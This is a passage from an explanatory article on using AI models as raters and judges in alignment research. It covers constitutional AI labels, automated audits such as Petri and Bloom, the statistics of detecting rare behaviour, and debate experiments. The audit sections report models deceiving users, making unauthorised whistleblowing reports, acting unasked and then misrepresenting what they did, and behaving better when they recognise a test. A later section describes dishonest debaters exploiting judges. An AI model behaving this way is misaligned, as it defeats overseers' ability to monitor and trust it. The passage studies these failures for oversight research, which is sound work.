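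Part of the model's advantage in that result came from better instructions, so the result doesn't show that a model is a better rater than a person. The human harm labels dated from the period when workers rewarded evasion, but the crowdworkers who judged the finished systems had new instructions to prefer answers that included an explanation. The principles could reflect what the team had learned since those labels were collected. Human raters could have followed the better instructions too if the team had paid for new labels.

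At AlpacaFarm's prices, from the following year, 182,831 human comparisons would have cost about $55,000, and the same number of synthetic ones about $1,100. The difference matters most to a team that expects to change its instructions repeatedly. Researchers who had once worked on instructing raters were now working on how to word principles. Bai and colleagues found that with too much training their assistant became preachy and added lines such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" to most answers to provocative requests. They rewrote some principles to discourage accusatory or exaggerated reactions, which seemed to improve the answers. They also found that the number of principles made no clear difference to harmlessness scores, though a larger set gave more varied revisions.

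The authors expected their method to "lower the barrier to experimentation". They suggested labeling answers along dozens of behavioral dimensions and studying how the resulting reward models correlate. For 24 dimensions, the labels would cost about $1.3 million if human or $26,000 if synthetic.

Price was one of several motives for Bai and colleagues. They wanted to avoid collecting new labels whenever they changed the objective, but they also wanted to supervise systems that might outperform people, and to have a standard short enough for outsiders to read. Cost probably mattered more to researchers with less money. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2024) say in *A Survey on Human Preference Learning for Large Language Models* that researchers turned to model feedback partly because most of them can't afford to hire human labelers.

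### AI labels against human labels

The 2022 reward model learned from a mixture of human and AI labels, so the experiment couldn't show how well AI labels work alone. Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google tested this in *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023). RLAIF, short for reinforcement learning from AI feedback, means training on a model's judgments. The team had a version of PaLM 2 compare pairs of answers that people had already compared, then trained one system on the human labels and another on the AI labels.

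In comparisons judged by people, the system trained on AI labels beat the starting model 71% of the time on summaries and 63% on helpful dialogue. The system trained on human labels beat it 73% and 64% of the time, and the differences between the two systems were small enough to be due to chance. On a third task, people rated 88% of answers harmless after training on AI labels, 76% after training on human labels, and 64% before either kind of training. The team estimated that AI labeling cost less than a tenth as much as human labeling.

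In AlpacaFarm, by contrast, GPT-4's labels had produced only about half as much improvement as human labels. Lee and colleagues had chosen the best prompt for each task by checking the model's verdicts against human ones, and had averaged two verdicts, one for each order of the answers. These steps may explain some of the difference. Their harmless rate also counts an empty refusal as harmless, so it doesn't measure the quality Anthropic wanted.

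### Testing the principles themselves

When written rules decide which answers a rater prefers, a contradiction in the rules can carry over into the training. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such contradictions on a scale that only synthetic raters made practical. They drew 150,000 random pairs from 3,307 values that an earlier study had found in Claude's conversations with users. Three language models wrote requests that set the two values in a pair against each other. In one, a user has 30 minutes before a board meeting and wants a paragraph promising, with no caveats, that a move to the cloud will save 50%. The models also wrote versions in which the user leaned towards one of the values. This produced more than 410,000 scenarios, from which the team selected a varied set of 300,000.

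Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered the scenarios. For each scenario, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favors it), then placed every answer on that scale. At least two models differed significantly in over 220,000 scenarios, and most of the models diverged in more than 70,000. Paying human raters 30 cents for each of the 3.6 million answers would have cost over a million dollars.

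Models from different companies may disagree just because the companies want different things, so Zhang and colleagues also checked the answers of five OpenAI models against the Model Spec, OpenAI's description of how its models should behave. If five models that share one rulebook give very different answers and every answer breaks the rules, a flaw in the rulebook is a likely cause. Three model judges, each given the whole Model Spec, voted on whether each answer complied. All five answers broke the rules in 0.7% of the scenarios where the answers differed least, and in 9.7% of those where they differed most.

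Some of the failures came from direct conflicts between principles. The Model Spec required models to assume that users have good intentions, but also restricted risky information. When a request might have come from a legitimate researcher, a model broke one principle by helping and another by refusing. Other passages were too vague. When a user asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one response stressed fairness and another stressed the market. The judges found that both violated the requirement of an objective point of view. The rules also had gaps. When a user in a dangerous area asked how to build a weapon for self-defense, every model declined to explain how to make a firearm. The judges passed both the responses that suggested safer forms of protection and those that offered no alternative.

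The judges often disagreed. Claude 4 Sonnet flagged 48% of answers, while OpenAI's o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged about 36%. Their overall agreement was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In one case, a parent wanted a science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the response left them out. o3 passed the response because it contained nothing false, while Claude marked the omission as a breach of factual accuracy. If one flag is enough to fail an answer, the 9.7% becomes 49.4%. On review, most of the disagreements were attributed to different readings of the text rather than oversights. The disagreements are therefore useful for finding unclear passages, but they leave the true rate of violations very uncertain.

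Human raters have to interpret unclear rules too. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of differences between models' stated and actual preferences, points out that conflicting principles leave both annotators and training algorithms with a lot of discretion. Cheap model judgments made it possible to trace this discretion to particular clauses. They have also created new work for people, who have to decide what the clauses should be. Zhang and colleagues describe a related study that consulted 1,002 members of the public about the principles and found that groups had conflicting priorities.

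### Audits by one model of another

The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* notes that model judges, which made preference labels cheap, also made it possible to evaluate finished systems on a large scale. Anthropic took this further with Petri, an auditing tool it released as free software in October 2025. A researcher writes a seed instruction, a short description of a situation to test. One model, the auditor, plans a scenario and talks to the model under test, the target. A third model, the judge, scores the transcript.

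Meridian Labs' *Petri Concepts*, part of the current documentation, gives the example of a user in a manic episode. The auditor might set the target up as an ordinary helpful assistant and open with a message containing warning signs, to see whether the target notices them. In other scenarios the auditor gives the target made-up tools, such as access to a company's email, and invents their results. The auditor can also rewind the conversation and try something else.

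Audits graded by models mostly save researchers' time. A team that builds an evaluation by hand has to construct the environment, write the emails and documents in it, run the models and read the transcripts. Anthropic estimates that Petri reduces the hands-on work of testing a hypothesis to minutes.

For the first release, Anthropic tested 14 models with 111 seed instructions, and the judge scored 36 traits, according to HackerNoon. If each instruction ran once per model, that makes 1,554 conversations and almost 56,000 scores. The traits included deception, power-seeking, and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the overall score for misaligned behavior, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 did best, at about 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro were among the worst, at over 0.4. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did slightly better than GPT-5, but it also tended to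 speculate about whether it was being tested, which makes its score harder to interpret.

A follow-up study of whistleblowing better shows what cheap audits allow. The team gave models routine tasks in fictional organizations and hid evidence of wrongdoing among the files. It then changed one feature of the scenario at a time and measured how often models reported the organization without permission. They reported it much less often when their instructions gave them less freedom to act, and somewhat less often when the leadership wasn't involved. But models sometimes tried to report plainly harmless acts, such as putting sugar in candy or dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that they were following a familiar kind of story more than trying to prevent harm. The experiment compared seven models under five conditions, and each comparison needed enough conversations to average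 out random variation.

By January 2026 the tool had 181 seed instructions. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) used two auditors, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, and three judges, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, so each target model had 362 conversations and received 1,086 sets of scores. Newer models generally did better than older ones. Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2, two recent models, did best, and rarely deceived users or helped them with dangerous requests. Grok 4 stood out for acting without being asked and then misrepresenting what it had done. Anthropic cautions that the scores mean little in absolute terms, because they depend on how many seed instructions invite a given behavior.

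When Anthropic handed Petri over in 2026, it reported that the tool had been part of its assessment of every new Claude model since Sonnet 4.5. Meridian Labs develops the current version, *Inspect Petri*, with the red team of the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models.

Bloom, a related tool, measures how often and how severely a chosen behavior occurs. Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025), in *Bloom*, applied it to four behaviors in 16 models. They found that the grader's scores correlated strongly with their own labels and reliably separated ordinary models from ones deliberately trained to misbehave. This is good evidence that the grader can rank models on fairly common behaviors. It is weaker evidence about rare ones, for which even a small rate of false alarms can outnumber the real cases.

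### The arithmetic of rare behavior

Suppose a behavior occurs in a fraction p of conversations. The chance of seeing no cases in n independent conversations is (1 − p)ⁿ, which is close to e^(−np) when p is small. That chance falls to 5% when np is about 3. So if an audit of n conversations finds no cases, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n.

Petri 2.0 ran 362 conversations per model, two for each of 181 scenarios. Finding no cases of a behavior in all 362 rules out an average rate above 0.8% across the scenarios, but finding none in a single scenario's two conversations rules out only rates above 78% for that scenario. To show that a behavior occurs less than once in 10,000 conversations, an auditor needs 30,000 conversations with no cases. At five minutes per transcript, a person would need 2,500 hours to read them all.

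The limit also applies only to conversations like those in the audit, which may be very different from ordinary use. An auditor that steers conversations towards problems may often elicit behavior that users would almost never see, so it is good at finding problems but not at estimating how common they are.

So far the calculation has assumed a perfect judge. Suppose instead that the judge flags 90% of the transcripts that contain the behavior and 1% of those that don't. With 100,000 transcripts, the results depend heavily on how common the behavior is.

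| True rate | Real cases | Real cases flagged | False alarms | Share of flags that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 10,000 | 9,000 | 900 | 91% |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 900 | 990 | 48% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 9 | 1,000 | 0.9% |

In the last row the researcher has about 1,009 flagged transcripts, of which nine are real. The number of flags alone can't show whether the behavior occurred, because there would have been about 1,000 if it never had, and chance typically moves the number of false alarms by about 30. Somebody has to read the flagged transcripts, which takes 84 hours at five minutes each, compared with more than 8,000 hours for the whole set. But nobody would have generated 100,000 transcripts without a cheap judge, so in practice the judge has added two weeks of work for a careful reader.

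The human reviewers have to be more accurate than the model judge. If they wrongly confirmed 1% of the false alarms, they would end up with about ten false cases alongside the nine real ones. Cheap crowdwork is unlikely to be accurate enough, so this kind of study increases the demand for expert judgment.

A second model judge could help. Requiring both judges to agree would leave about ten false alarms and eight real cases if their errors were independent, but about 500 false alarms if the second judge repeated half of the first's. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, make the same point about safety measures. If ten measures each fail 10% of the time, all ten will fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if their failures always coincide. Judges from different companies may share fewer errors, though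 they may still have learned from much of the same text.

Missed cases are harder to deal with. In the last row of the table, one real case is among nearly 99,000 transcripts that the judge passed, and people would have to read most of them to have a good chance of finding it. Researchers can estimate how many cases a judge misses by planting known ones, for instance with deliberately misaligned models like those in the Bloom study, but the accuracy of the estimate depends on how closely the planted cases resemble the ones nobody has thought of.

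### What the grader can't recognize

The main objection to automated audits is that they find only what the grader can detect. A grader that can't detect why an answer is dangerous will pass it, no matter how many conversations it grades. The models that write the scenarios have limits too. Zhang and colleagues report that their data underrepresents real biological and chemical risks because safety measures blocked many attempts to generate such requests. A human expert with permission to write them would not have had this problem.

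Target models can also recognize an audit and behave better during it. For Petri 2.0, Anthropic had people rewrite the seed instructions and added a model that checked whether each of the auditor's moves was plausible. Together these changes roughly halved the rate at which Claude models mentioned being in a test. This rate covers only suspicions a model writes down, and Anthropic has no firm evidence about unwritten ones.

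Anthropic argues that a positive finding from an automated audit doesn't depend on the judge's general reliability. Once a judge has flagged a transcript in which a model lies to its user, a person can read it and confirm the lie. This argument is convincing for claims that a behavior exists, but it doesn't support claims that a behavior is absent, because those depend on the judge not having missed it.

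Another reply is that without automation, audits would realistically be much smaller. People also overlook things, and a team that can read a few hundred transcripts will miss most rare behaviors because they don't come up. An automated audit covers many more situations, and researchers can repeat it on each new model. They can also replace the scenarios. Anthropic noted when it announced Bloom that evaluations become obsolete when they leak into training data or models become too capable for them. Bai and colleagues mention another benefit, that fewer people have to spend their days provoking a model into producing abuse or instructions for violence. This benefit is only partial, because the transcripts that still need a human reader are often the most disturbing ones.

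Bai and colleagues also warned that reducing the need for human feedback makes it easier to release systems that people haven't properly observed. Petri 2.0 contains a small example of why observation matters. After Anthropic's researchers made the scenarios more realistic, several models took fewer drastic actions on their own initiative, which looked like better behavior. When the researchers read the transcripts, they found that some models had probably missed the opportunities to misbehave, which now came later in the conversation and were surrounded by mundane material.

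## Debate experiments with human judges and with model judges

When a model judge flags a transcript, a person can confirm the problem only if they can recognize it. Recognizing problems gets harder as AI systems learn things their reviewers don't know. In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed debate as a remedy. Two equally capable AI systems argue for different answers to a question, and a less capable judge picks the winner. Training rewards the systems for winning, so if it is harder to lie than to refute a lie, they should learn to tell the truth.

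Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, argued that only experiments with people could show whether debate works. They expected debate to improve the verdicts of a judge who gives up a bias once somebody points it out, and to worsen those of a judge who welcomes any argument that supports the bias. Debate might therefore work only for judges above some threshold of ability, and nobody knew whether people were above it.

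AI systems couldn't yet debate in ordinary language, so Irving and Askell proposed having people play the debaters as well as the judges. They admitted that expert debaters might be expensive, but pointed out that machine learning is a well-funded field. In one informal trial, a debate about theoretical computer science, a lay judge sided with the lying expert because of a misunderstanding that the honest expert never noticed. In a second debate they let a judge ask questions, which fixed the problem. They wanted social scientists to find out how well untrained people judge, whether good judges can be identified in advance, whether skill at judging carries over between subjects, and whether training or teamwork improves it.

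Five years later language models could debate, and some researchers made the opposite substitution, using models as the judges too.

### One question in four formats

Many of the experiments use questions about old science fiction stories from QuALITY, a reading-comprehension dataset. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022), in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*, give the example of a story in which an alien ship has trapped some people. The question is about the ship's main concern. The right answer is delivering its passengers unharmed to its masters, and the wrong one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters.

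In the direct-answer baseline, the judge sees only the question and the two answers. This shows how well the judge does without help. Some experiments also let the judge read the story in a separate condition, to show how much better a fully informed judge would do.

Two debaters who have read the story argue before a judge who hasn't. One quotes the ship's machine, which begs the passengers not to hurt themselves because its masters would be displeased. The other replies that these masters are probably bounty hunters, who would want their captives undamaged. The first debater then points out that the story never mentions bounty hunters, and quotes the machine saying that its masters only want to question and examine the passengers.

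In consultancy, a single expert, the consultant, argues for an answer assigned by the experimenters, which is wrong half the time, and the judge can ask questions. A consultant defending the bounty hunters would quote the line about displeased masters and omit the examination, so the judge would have to uncover it through questions. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) designed this format in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a worst case of training on human feedback, in which the system argues for a falsehood and nobody is there to contradict it.

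In open consultancy, the consultant argues for the answer it believes is correct. That answer is usually right, but when it is wrong, the consultant may still persuade the judge to accept it. In open debate, one debater likewise chooses an answer, and the other argues the opposite side.

### People as judges

The first results were discouraging. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), largely the same group hired 14 writers to argue for right and wrong answers to questions about stories, and 194 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to judge the arguments. The judges could look at the story for 90 seconds. Relevant excerpts made them more accurate, but adding arguments to the excerpts did not help further. The group paid 15 cents per verdict, plus 40 cents if it was correct, or an average of 41 cents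 for a worker who is right 65% of the time.

Debaters in that experiment couldn't answer each other, so the follow-up added counter-arguments by ten writers. The team tried out 32 judges, kept the better 16, and gave them up to five minutes per judgment. These judges were right 74.8% of the time with excerpts alone, 72.8% after reading the arguments, and 72.2% after the counter-arguments. The differences were small enough to be due to chance.

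Michael and colleagues got a positive result after making several changes. They hid the story from the judges, let the judges question the debaters for as many rounds as they liked for a small score penalty, and recruited skilled debaters. Their 19 participants included 12 members of New York University's debate team. Over seven months, the participants took turns debating and judging, and completed 154 debates and 96 consultancies. Judges were right in 84% of the debates and 74% of the consultancies.

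In another 87 debates and 76 consultancies, GPT-4 played the experts. Judges were right in 78% of the debates and 80% of the consultancies, which is no real difference. GPT-4 was bad at defending wrong answers. In consultancies, judges were right 87% of the time when it defended the wrong answer and only 74% of the time when it defended the right one. Human consultants who defended the wrong answer fooled judges 40% of the time.

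In 38% of the mistaken debate verdicts, the judge had overlooked a clear argument by the honest debater. In 29%, the dishonest debater had appealed to a false intuition, and in 25%, the judge had ended the debate after one round, before anyone could refute a lie. The judges' skill varied widely, and the two best made no mistakes in 36 debates. These findings begin to answer Irving and Askell's questions about people, but only for judges without strong opinions, because the debates were about obscure science fiction stories on which nobody had prior views.

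### Both kinds of judge on the same task

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) also used QuALITY. GPT-4-Turbo played the expert, with best-of-16 sampling to make its arguments more persuasive. The team recruited 30 human judges and kept 21, based on how well they agreed with one another and explained their verdicts. Model judges were given the same kind of question.

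| Format | People correct | Model judge correct |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 60% | 48% |
| Consultancy | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

Debate ranked first with both human and model judges, beating direct answering by 28 percentage points in each case. Its advantage over consultancy, in which the judge questions a single unreliable expert, was 10 points with human judges and 22 with model judges. Questioning the expert helped people a lot, while the model judge did little better than chance. A team with only model judges would have ranked the formats correctly but greatly overestimated how much adding an opponent helps human judges.

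The human results came from 953 verdicts. Including training and trial runs, the judges gave 6,476 verdicts and spent over a thousand hours on them, an average of at least nine minutes each. At $20 an hour, that is about $3 per verdict, ten times what a crowdworker's judgment cost in AlpacaFarm. Testing took four weeks, after five weeks of trial runs.

Khan and colleagues used model judges for the part of their study that needed many more verdicts. In a tournament of 20 debaters, judges reached the truth more often when more persuasive debaters argued against copies of themselves. More persuasive consultants, however, misled the judge more often. This matters because training would make debaters more persuasive. The evidence from human judges is thinner but consistent with these results. Michael and colleagues found that accuracy rose in debates and fell in consultancies when skilled people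 argued in place of GPT-4.

### Nine tasks without people

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind used models instead of people as judges "to reduce cost and enable faster iteration speed". This let them test nine tasks instead of one, with 128 questions from each, using about 5 million model calls.

The range of tasks had a scientific purpose. In the QuALITY experiments, the debaters know more than the judge only because the experimenters hide the story from the judge. Future AI systems will probably also reason better than their supervisors, and hiding a text doesn't imitate that. Of the nine tasks, three had a hidden article, five had none and covered mathematics, logic, graduate-level science, general knowledge and common misconceptions, and one combined text with images. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro acted as the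 experts, and the judges were the same model and three weaker ones.

Debate beat consultancy across the tasks. Compared with direct answering, the results were mixed:

- On tasks with a hidden article, debate helped every judge except the weakest, Gemma 7B. Simply reading the article helped more.
- On the five text tasks without one, debate helped GPT-3.5 slightly and made no clear difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro. It made Gemma 7B less accurate, and also Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was then judging its equals.
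- On the image task, debate and direct answering were too close to separate.

Some of debate's success on QuALITY may therefore have come from revealing hidden evidence rather than helping the judge reason. Researchers who used only one reading task would have struggled to see this.

In open consultancy, where the consultant chose its own answer, judges believed it about equally often whether it was right or wrong, so training on their verdicts could reinforce its mistakes. In open debate, judges caught wrong choices much more often, but also rejected more of the correct ones. Many variations, including fewer rounds and worked examples for the judge, had little effect. Asking the judge to reason in writing first either made no difference or lowered accuracy. Stronger debaters raised accuracy, but by less than Khan and colleagues had found.

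The team gave two reasons for not using human judges, cost and speed, and speed was probably the more important. The main comparison requires one debate and two consultancies for each of 1,152 questions. At 11 minutes a session, people would need about 630 hours, or $13,000 at $20 an hour, which a company of Google's size could have paid. The variations would have multiplied the cost, and each one could have meant weeks of waiting.

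Because the study had no human judges, the mixed result has at least two explanations. Debate may do little for a judge who can already see all the evidence, or these particular models may have been bad at following debates. Kenton and colleagues suspected the second might contribute, because developers train models to answer questions directly and rarely to weigh two sides of an argument. They called for further studies with human judges and said a key uncertainty was how well people can follow and judge the arguments of superhuman AI.

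### Debate as a source of training labels

Debate was originally meant to produce verdicts for training. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested whether it helps a weak judge produce better labels. One model answered 976 programming problems or 120 visual logic puzzles, and a second model, the critic, could agree or disagree. A weaker model then decided whether the answer was correct. Automatic tests and answer keys showed which answers were correct, so the experiment needed no human verdicts.

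Debate raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over open consultancy in three of five pairings of debaters and judges, and made no difference in the other two. The score gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. Most of the gain came from approving fewer wrong answers. Approving a wrong answer does more harm in training than rejecting a right one because it rewards bad work. Two conditions held only in the three pairings that improved: the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong, and the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarizing them. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as the authors say.

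A single critique produced nearly all of the benefit, and further rebuttals added nothing measurable. *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) had already given some reason to expect this. On its easier questions, judges were right 73.5% of the time with one consultant, 82.2% with two who argued for opposite answers without replying to each other, and 82.5% with full debate. On harder questions, they were right 56.7% of the time with one consultant, 62.0% with two and 65.7% with full debate, so replying to each other did seem to help there.

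If developers intend to have models produce the labels, a model is the right judge to test, and Elasky and colleagues provide direct evidence about that use. For human judges, they provide only a hypothesis, that a critic helps just those who check its claims. The many overlooked arguments in the 2023 experiment suggest that people often don't check.

The low price of model judges also made it easier to study questions with no right answer. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2025) had four models debate 145 moral dilemmas and matters of opinion in every pairing, with Claude 3.5 Haiku as the only judge. Debaters won more often when they defended the side they had favored beforehand. But with no correct answers to compare against, the study could measure only what persuaded that judge, so the finding may not hold for a human audience.

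### Judges who already have an opinion

Irving and Askell worried about confirmation bias, among other weaknesses, so Rahman, Issaka and colleagues looked for judges with strong views about COVID-19 for *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). They screened 650 people and selected 34 with mainstream beliefs and 34 skeptics, who judged factual claims in 448 debates and 448 consultancies led by GPT-4o.

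Debate raised accuracy from 63.2% to 70.1%, and both groups gained about 7 points. After consultancy, accuracy was 60.0%, slightly lower than before. Debate led consultancy by about 10 points, as it did in the two QuALITY experiments that compared these formats with human judges. Because the gap was similar with different people and different material, it is good evidence that two opposing debaters help human judges more than a lone advisor does.

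The team then gave GPT-4o the human judges' demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs and had it judge as if it were those people. In debates, these imitations were right 78.5% of the time, compared with 69.8% for GPT-4o without a persona. The team sees this as a sign that such judges could help supervise advanced AI.

However, a judge that is 8 points more accurate than people fails as a simulation of them. The personas didn't bring the model's debate verdicts closer to the human judges' verdicts either. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without personas and 66.1% with them. Without personas, its accuracy almost equaled theirs, but it still disagreed with them on nearly a third of the cases. If its mistakes had been unrelated to theirs, they would have agreed on about 58% of the verdicts by chance.

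The most recent comparison found a larger difference. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technical subjects, such as mirror life. Each person judged only one debate, so nothing learned in one could affect the next. Claude Opus 4.5 played the experts. The human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it, while consultancy brought no improvement. Among the model judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90% and Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be chance.

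The models were already right about 85% of the time, so debate had much less to correct, and these figures don't show that people are the better judges. Among the 92 people, correct answers rose from 38 to 53, but with a group that small, a final accuracy of 57.6% isn't clearly better than guessing. The experiments do show that debate's effect on a model judge is a poor guide to its effect on people. The evidence has also become unequal, with more than 75,000 model decisions and 507 human ones.

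Researchers kept using human judges after model judges became available, but asked them a narrower range of questions. Kenton and colleagues found that more capable models judged better across all their tasks, so skill at judging seems to carry over between subjects for models. Irving and Askell had asked whether it does for people, but none of the human experiments could answer that, because each judge saw either one kind of material or a single debate. A test in which 30 people each judged 20 debates in each of nine subjects would take about 1,000 hours and cost $20,000. Khan and colleagues used as much human time on one subject, so the price of judgments alone doesn't explain why none of these studies ran such a test.

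### The error rate that debate theory needs

Theorists of debate explicitly assume that people are reliable. They imagine an ideal procedure that settles a hard question by breaking it into very many small ones and asking a person some of them. Running the whole procedure would take far too long, so the debaters argue about what its result would be, and the person answers only the few small questions on which they end up disagreeing.

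As with reward models, random human mistakes average out and systematic ones don't. One proposal is to assume that systematic mistakes are rare without assuming that anyone knows where they are. If H(x) is the human answer to question x, and μ describes how often each question comes up, the assumption is

Probability that H(x) is wrong, for x drawn from μ, ≤ ε

Alice argues that a statement is true and Bob that it is false. An extra rule lets Bob replace human answers with any others, as long as his choices would affect no more than a fraction ε of the questions in μ. With ideal players, Alice can win only if her argument would survive any set of human errors of that size.

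Choosing μ is difficult. People might be wrong about only 1% of the questions they ordinarily meet, but debaters trained to win could steer every argument into that 1%. Researchers therefore need to know how often people err on the questions that skilled debaters actually put to them, and measuring this requires people and questions with known answers. Where no answer is known, researchers could compare ordinary judges with expert teams who have much more time, which costs even more.

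An experiment with a model judge can't measure ε, the human error rate, because it measures the model's errors. Even a model with exactly the human error rate wouldn't be an adequate substitute, since a dishonest debater exploits particular mistakes, and Rahman and colleagues found that equally accurate people and models often disagree. The same problem affects training. Carro and colleagues cite a 2026 experiment in which debaters trained with a weak model judge improved at mathematics but also learned to exploit the judge. Debaters trained to persuade people would look for human weaknesses instead.

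In *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026) show how much can depend on how accurately people check. In their method, a person accepts an AI system's claim, such as that a conference schedule has no conflicts, after it passes enough random checks. Suppose a flawed schedule passes each check at most 90% of the time, including when the person makes a mistake. The person then needs 29 passed checks to keep the chance of accepting a flawed schedule below 5%. If they carry out each check correctly 99% of the time, the method guarantees that a sound schedule has at least a 75% chance of passing all 29. At 95% per check, the guarantee falls to 23%. Zhang and colleagues also ran simulations in which a second model did the checking. They state that these don't estimate human reliability, because no human took part.

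## Errors that people make when they judge AI

People who check an AI system's answer usually know what the answer is and expect it to be right. This may lead to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and trust information that fits what they already believe. People can also be persuaded by bad arguments, forget their own choices and enjoy flattery. To study one of these weaknesses cheaply with synthetic raters, a researcher needs to know whether the raters share it and whether it leads them to the same mistakes as people.

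### Checking an answer and becoming surer of it

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) had 106 freelancers in the UK answer 48 two-choice questions over several weeks. The questions covered contract law, the law of evidence, surgery, and translation into Lojban, an invented language. Participants first estimated how likely each answer was to be correct, then read GPT-4's answer and gave a second estimate. They gave a final estimate after about 20 minutes of online research without chatbots. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, but the team told participants only that it was right "most of the time, but not all of the time".

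Half the participants also got research guidance, a list of six questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer. In one Lojban task, the two translations differed by a single word, and the guidance included looking up both words.

Participants were right 73% of the time with the guidance and 74% without it, about as often as if they had accepted every answer GPT-4 gave. Their confidence in GPT-4's answers rose after their research, even when the answers were wrong, although it rose more when they were right. One participant explained that the AI must be correct because nothing had specifically contradicted its answer.

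That reasoning makes some sense in itself. Suppose an adviser is right 75% of the time, and a search would expose 40% of its mistakes. If the search finds nothing wrong, confidence should rise from 75% to 83%. If it exposes a mistake, confidence should drop to zero, so average confidence in the wrong answers should fall to 50%. Even if searches expose only 10% of mistakes, that average should fall slightly, to 69%. In the experiment it rose, which suggests that people gave too much weight to evidence that supported the adviser. However, GPT-4 was wrong on only 12 questions, and for some of them the material easiest to find online may have been misleading.

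Paying extra for correct answers didn't remove the effect. The first 67 participants earned $17.50 per question, or $840 for the whole set. The other 39 could also earn $15 for each correct answer, according to the longer version of the paper, *Confirmation bias* (2025), and they too became more confident in wrong answers. At these rates, the total would have been roughly $110,000, or more than $20 for each of the 5,088 final verdicts, about 70 times what AlpacaFarm paid for a crowdworker's judgment.

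Ten more people answered the questions without AI help. They averaged 73%, but their scores varied much more than those of the 106 people who saw GPT-4's answers. Two scored about 90% and 88%, higher than anyone in the larger group, and two others scored 50% and 58%, lower than nearly everyone in it. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but seeing the AI's answers seems to have pulled the scores of both good and bad researchers towards the AI's own accuracy.

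The experiment tested a weak form of help on people without expertise. For the questions GPT-4 got wrong, experts thought only 39% of the guidance would steer a non-expert towards the right answer. Recchia and colleagues therefore say that their results are little evidence of how well more elaborate methods, such as debate over several rounds, would work, and that experts might show less bias.

Recchia and colleagues cite five papers that observed confirmation bias in language models, and warn that it could affect studies with model judges too. A model might therefore be a rough substitute for human judges in research on the bias. But the team didn't give its 48 questions to model judges, so nobody knows whether those questions would mislead models.

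A smaller experiment by the same team allows a loose comparison between people and model judges. In it, 192 people each discussed four questions with GPT-3.5, which was right 75% of the time when asked directly. People who only talked to it were right 69% of the time. Those who first read its arguments for both answers were right 73% of the time, which was not clearly better overall, but they did better on the questions the AI got wrong. Kenton and colleagues' model judges had made the same gain but rejected more right answers. Someone who had studied only models would have expected people to do that too, but in this experiment they didn't.

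The team also tried to build a cheap synthetic rater that imitated their best human researchers. They trained GPT-4o on 72 records of how the two top scorers had looked for answers, then had it write similar records for 362 new questions. GPT-4o did no better when it wrote these records than when it was asked for the answer directly.

### Success without checking

A more encouraging result came in 2022, when Bowman and colleagues reported that people who could talk to a language model answered difficult questions better than either people or the model alone. Bowman's team suggested that close questioning had helped, such as cross-examining the model or asking it for specific facts. If so, ordinary conversation might already let people supervise a system that knows more than they do.

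Recchia and colleagues obtained the transcripts and reanalyzed 399 attempts at questions from MMLU, a test of factual knowledge. People who answered correctly had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages, and those who answered wrongly had sent 5.6. Accuracy was highest when people sent none. They found the same pattern in a repeat of the experiment with a stronger model. They suggest that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest.

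A person who answers the questions they know and copies a model on the rest can score higher than either would alone. Suppose the person knows the answers to 40 of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60, getting 15 of them right, for a total of 55. The model is right 70% of the time, both on the questions the person knows and on the rest. If the person answers the first 40 and copies the model on the other 60, the total is 82. That is 12 points more than the model's score, though the person hasn't found any flaws in its reasoning. The advantage disappears once the model correctly answers every question the person knows.

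The reanalysis doesn't prove that this happened. Hard questions probably led to both longer conversations and more mistakes, which would produce the same pattern even if close questioning helped. The explanation also doesn't cover the other half of the 2022 study, which used the long stories of QuALITY. People had five minutes per question, too little to read the story, so they couldn't have known many answers beforehand. In that half, Recchia and colleagues found no link between the length of a conversation and its success.

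Still, the strategy depends on how a person's knowledge overlaps with the model's. An experimenter who replaced the person with a weaker model would measure a different overlap. If the two models had the same gaps in their knowledge, the weaker one would add little.

### Answers that persuade a hurried reader

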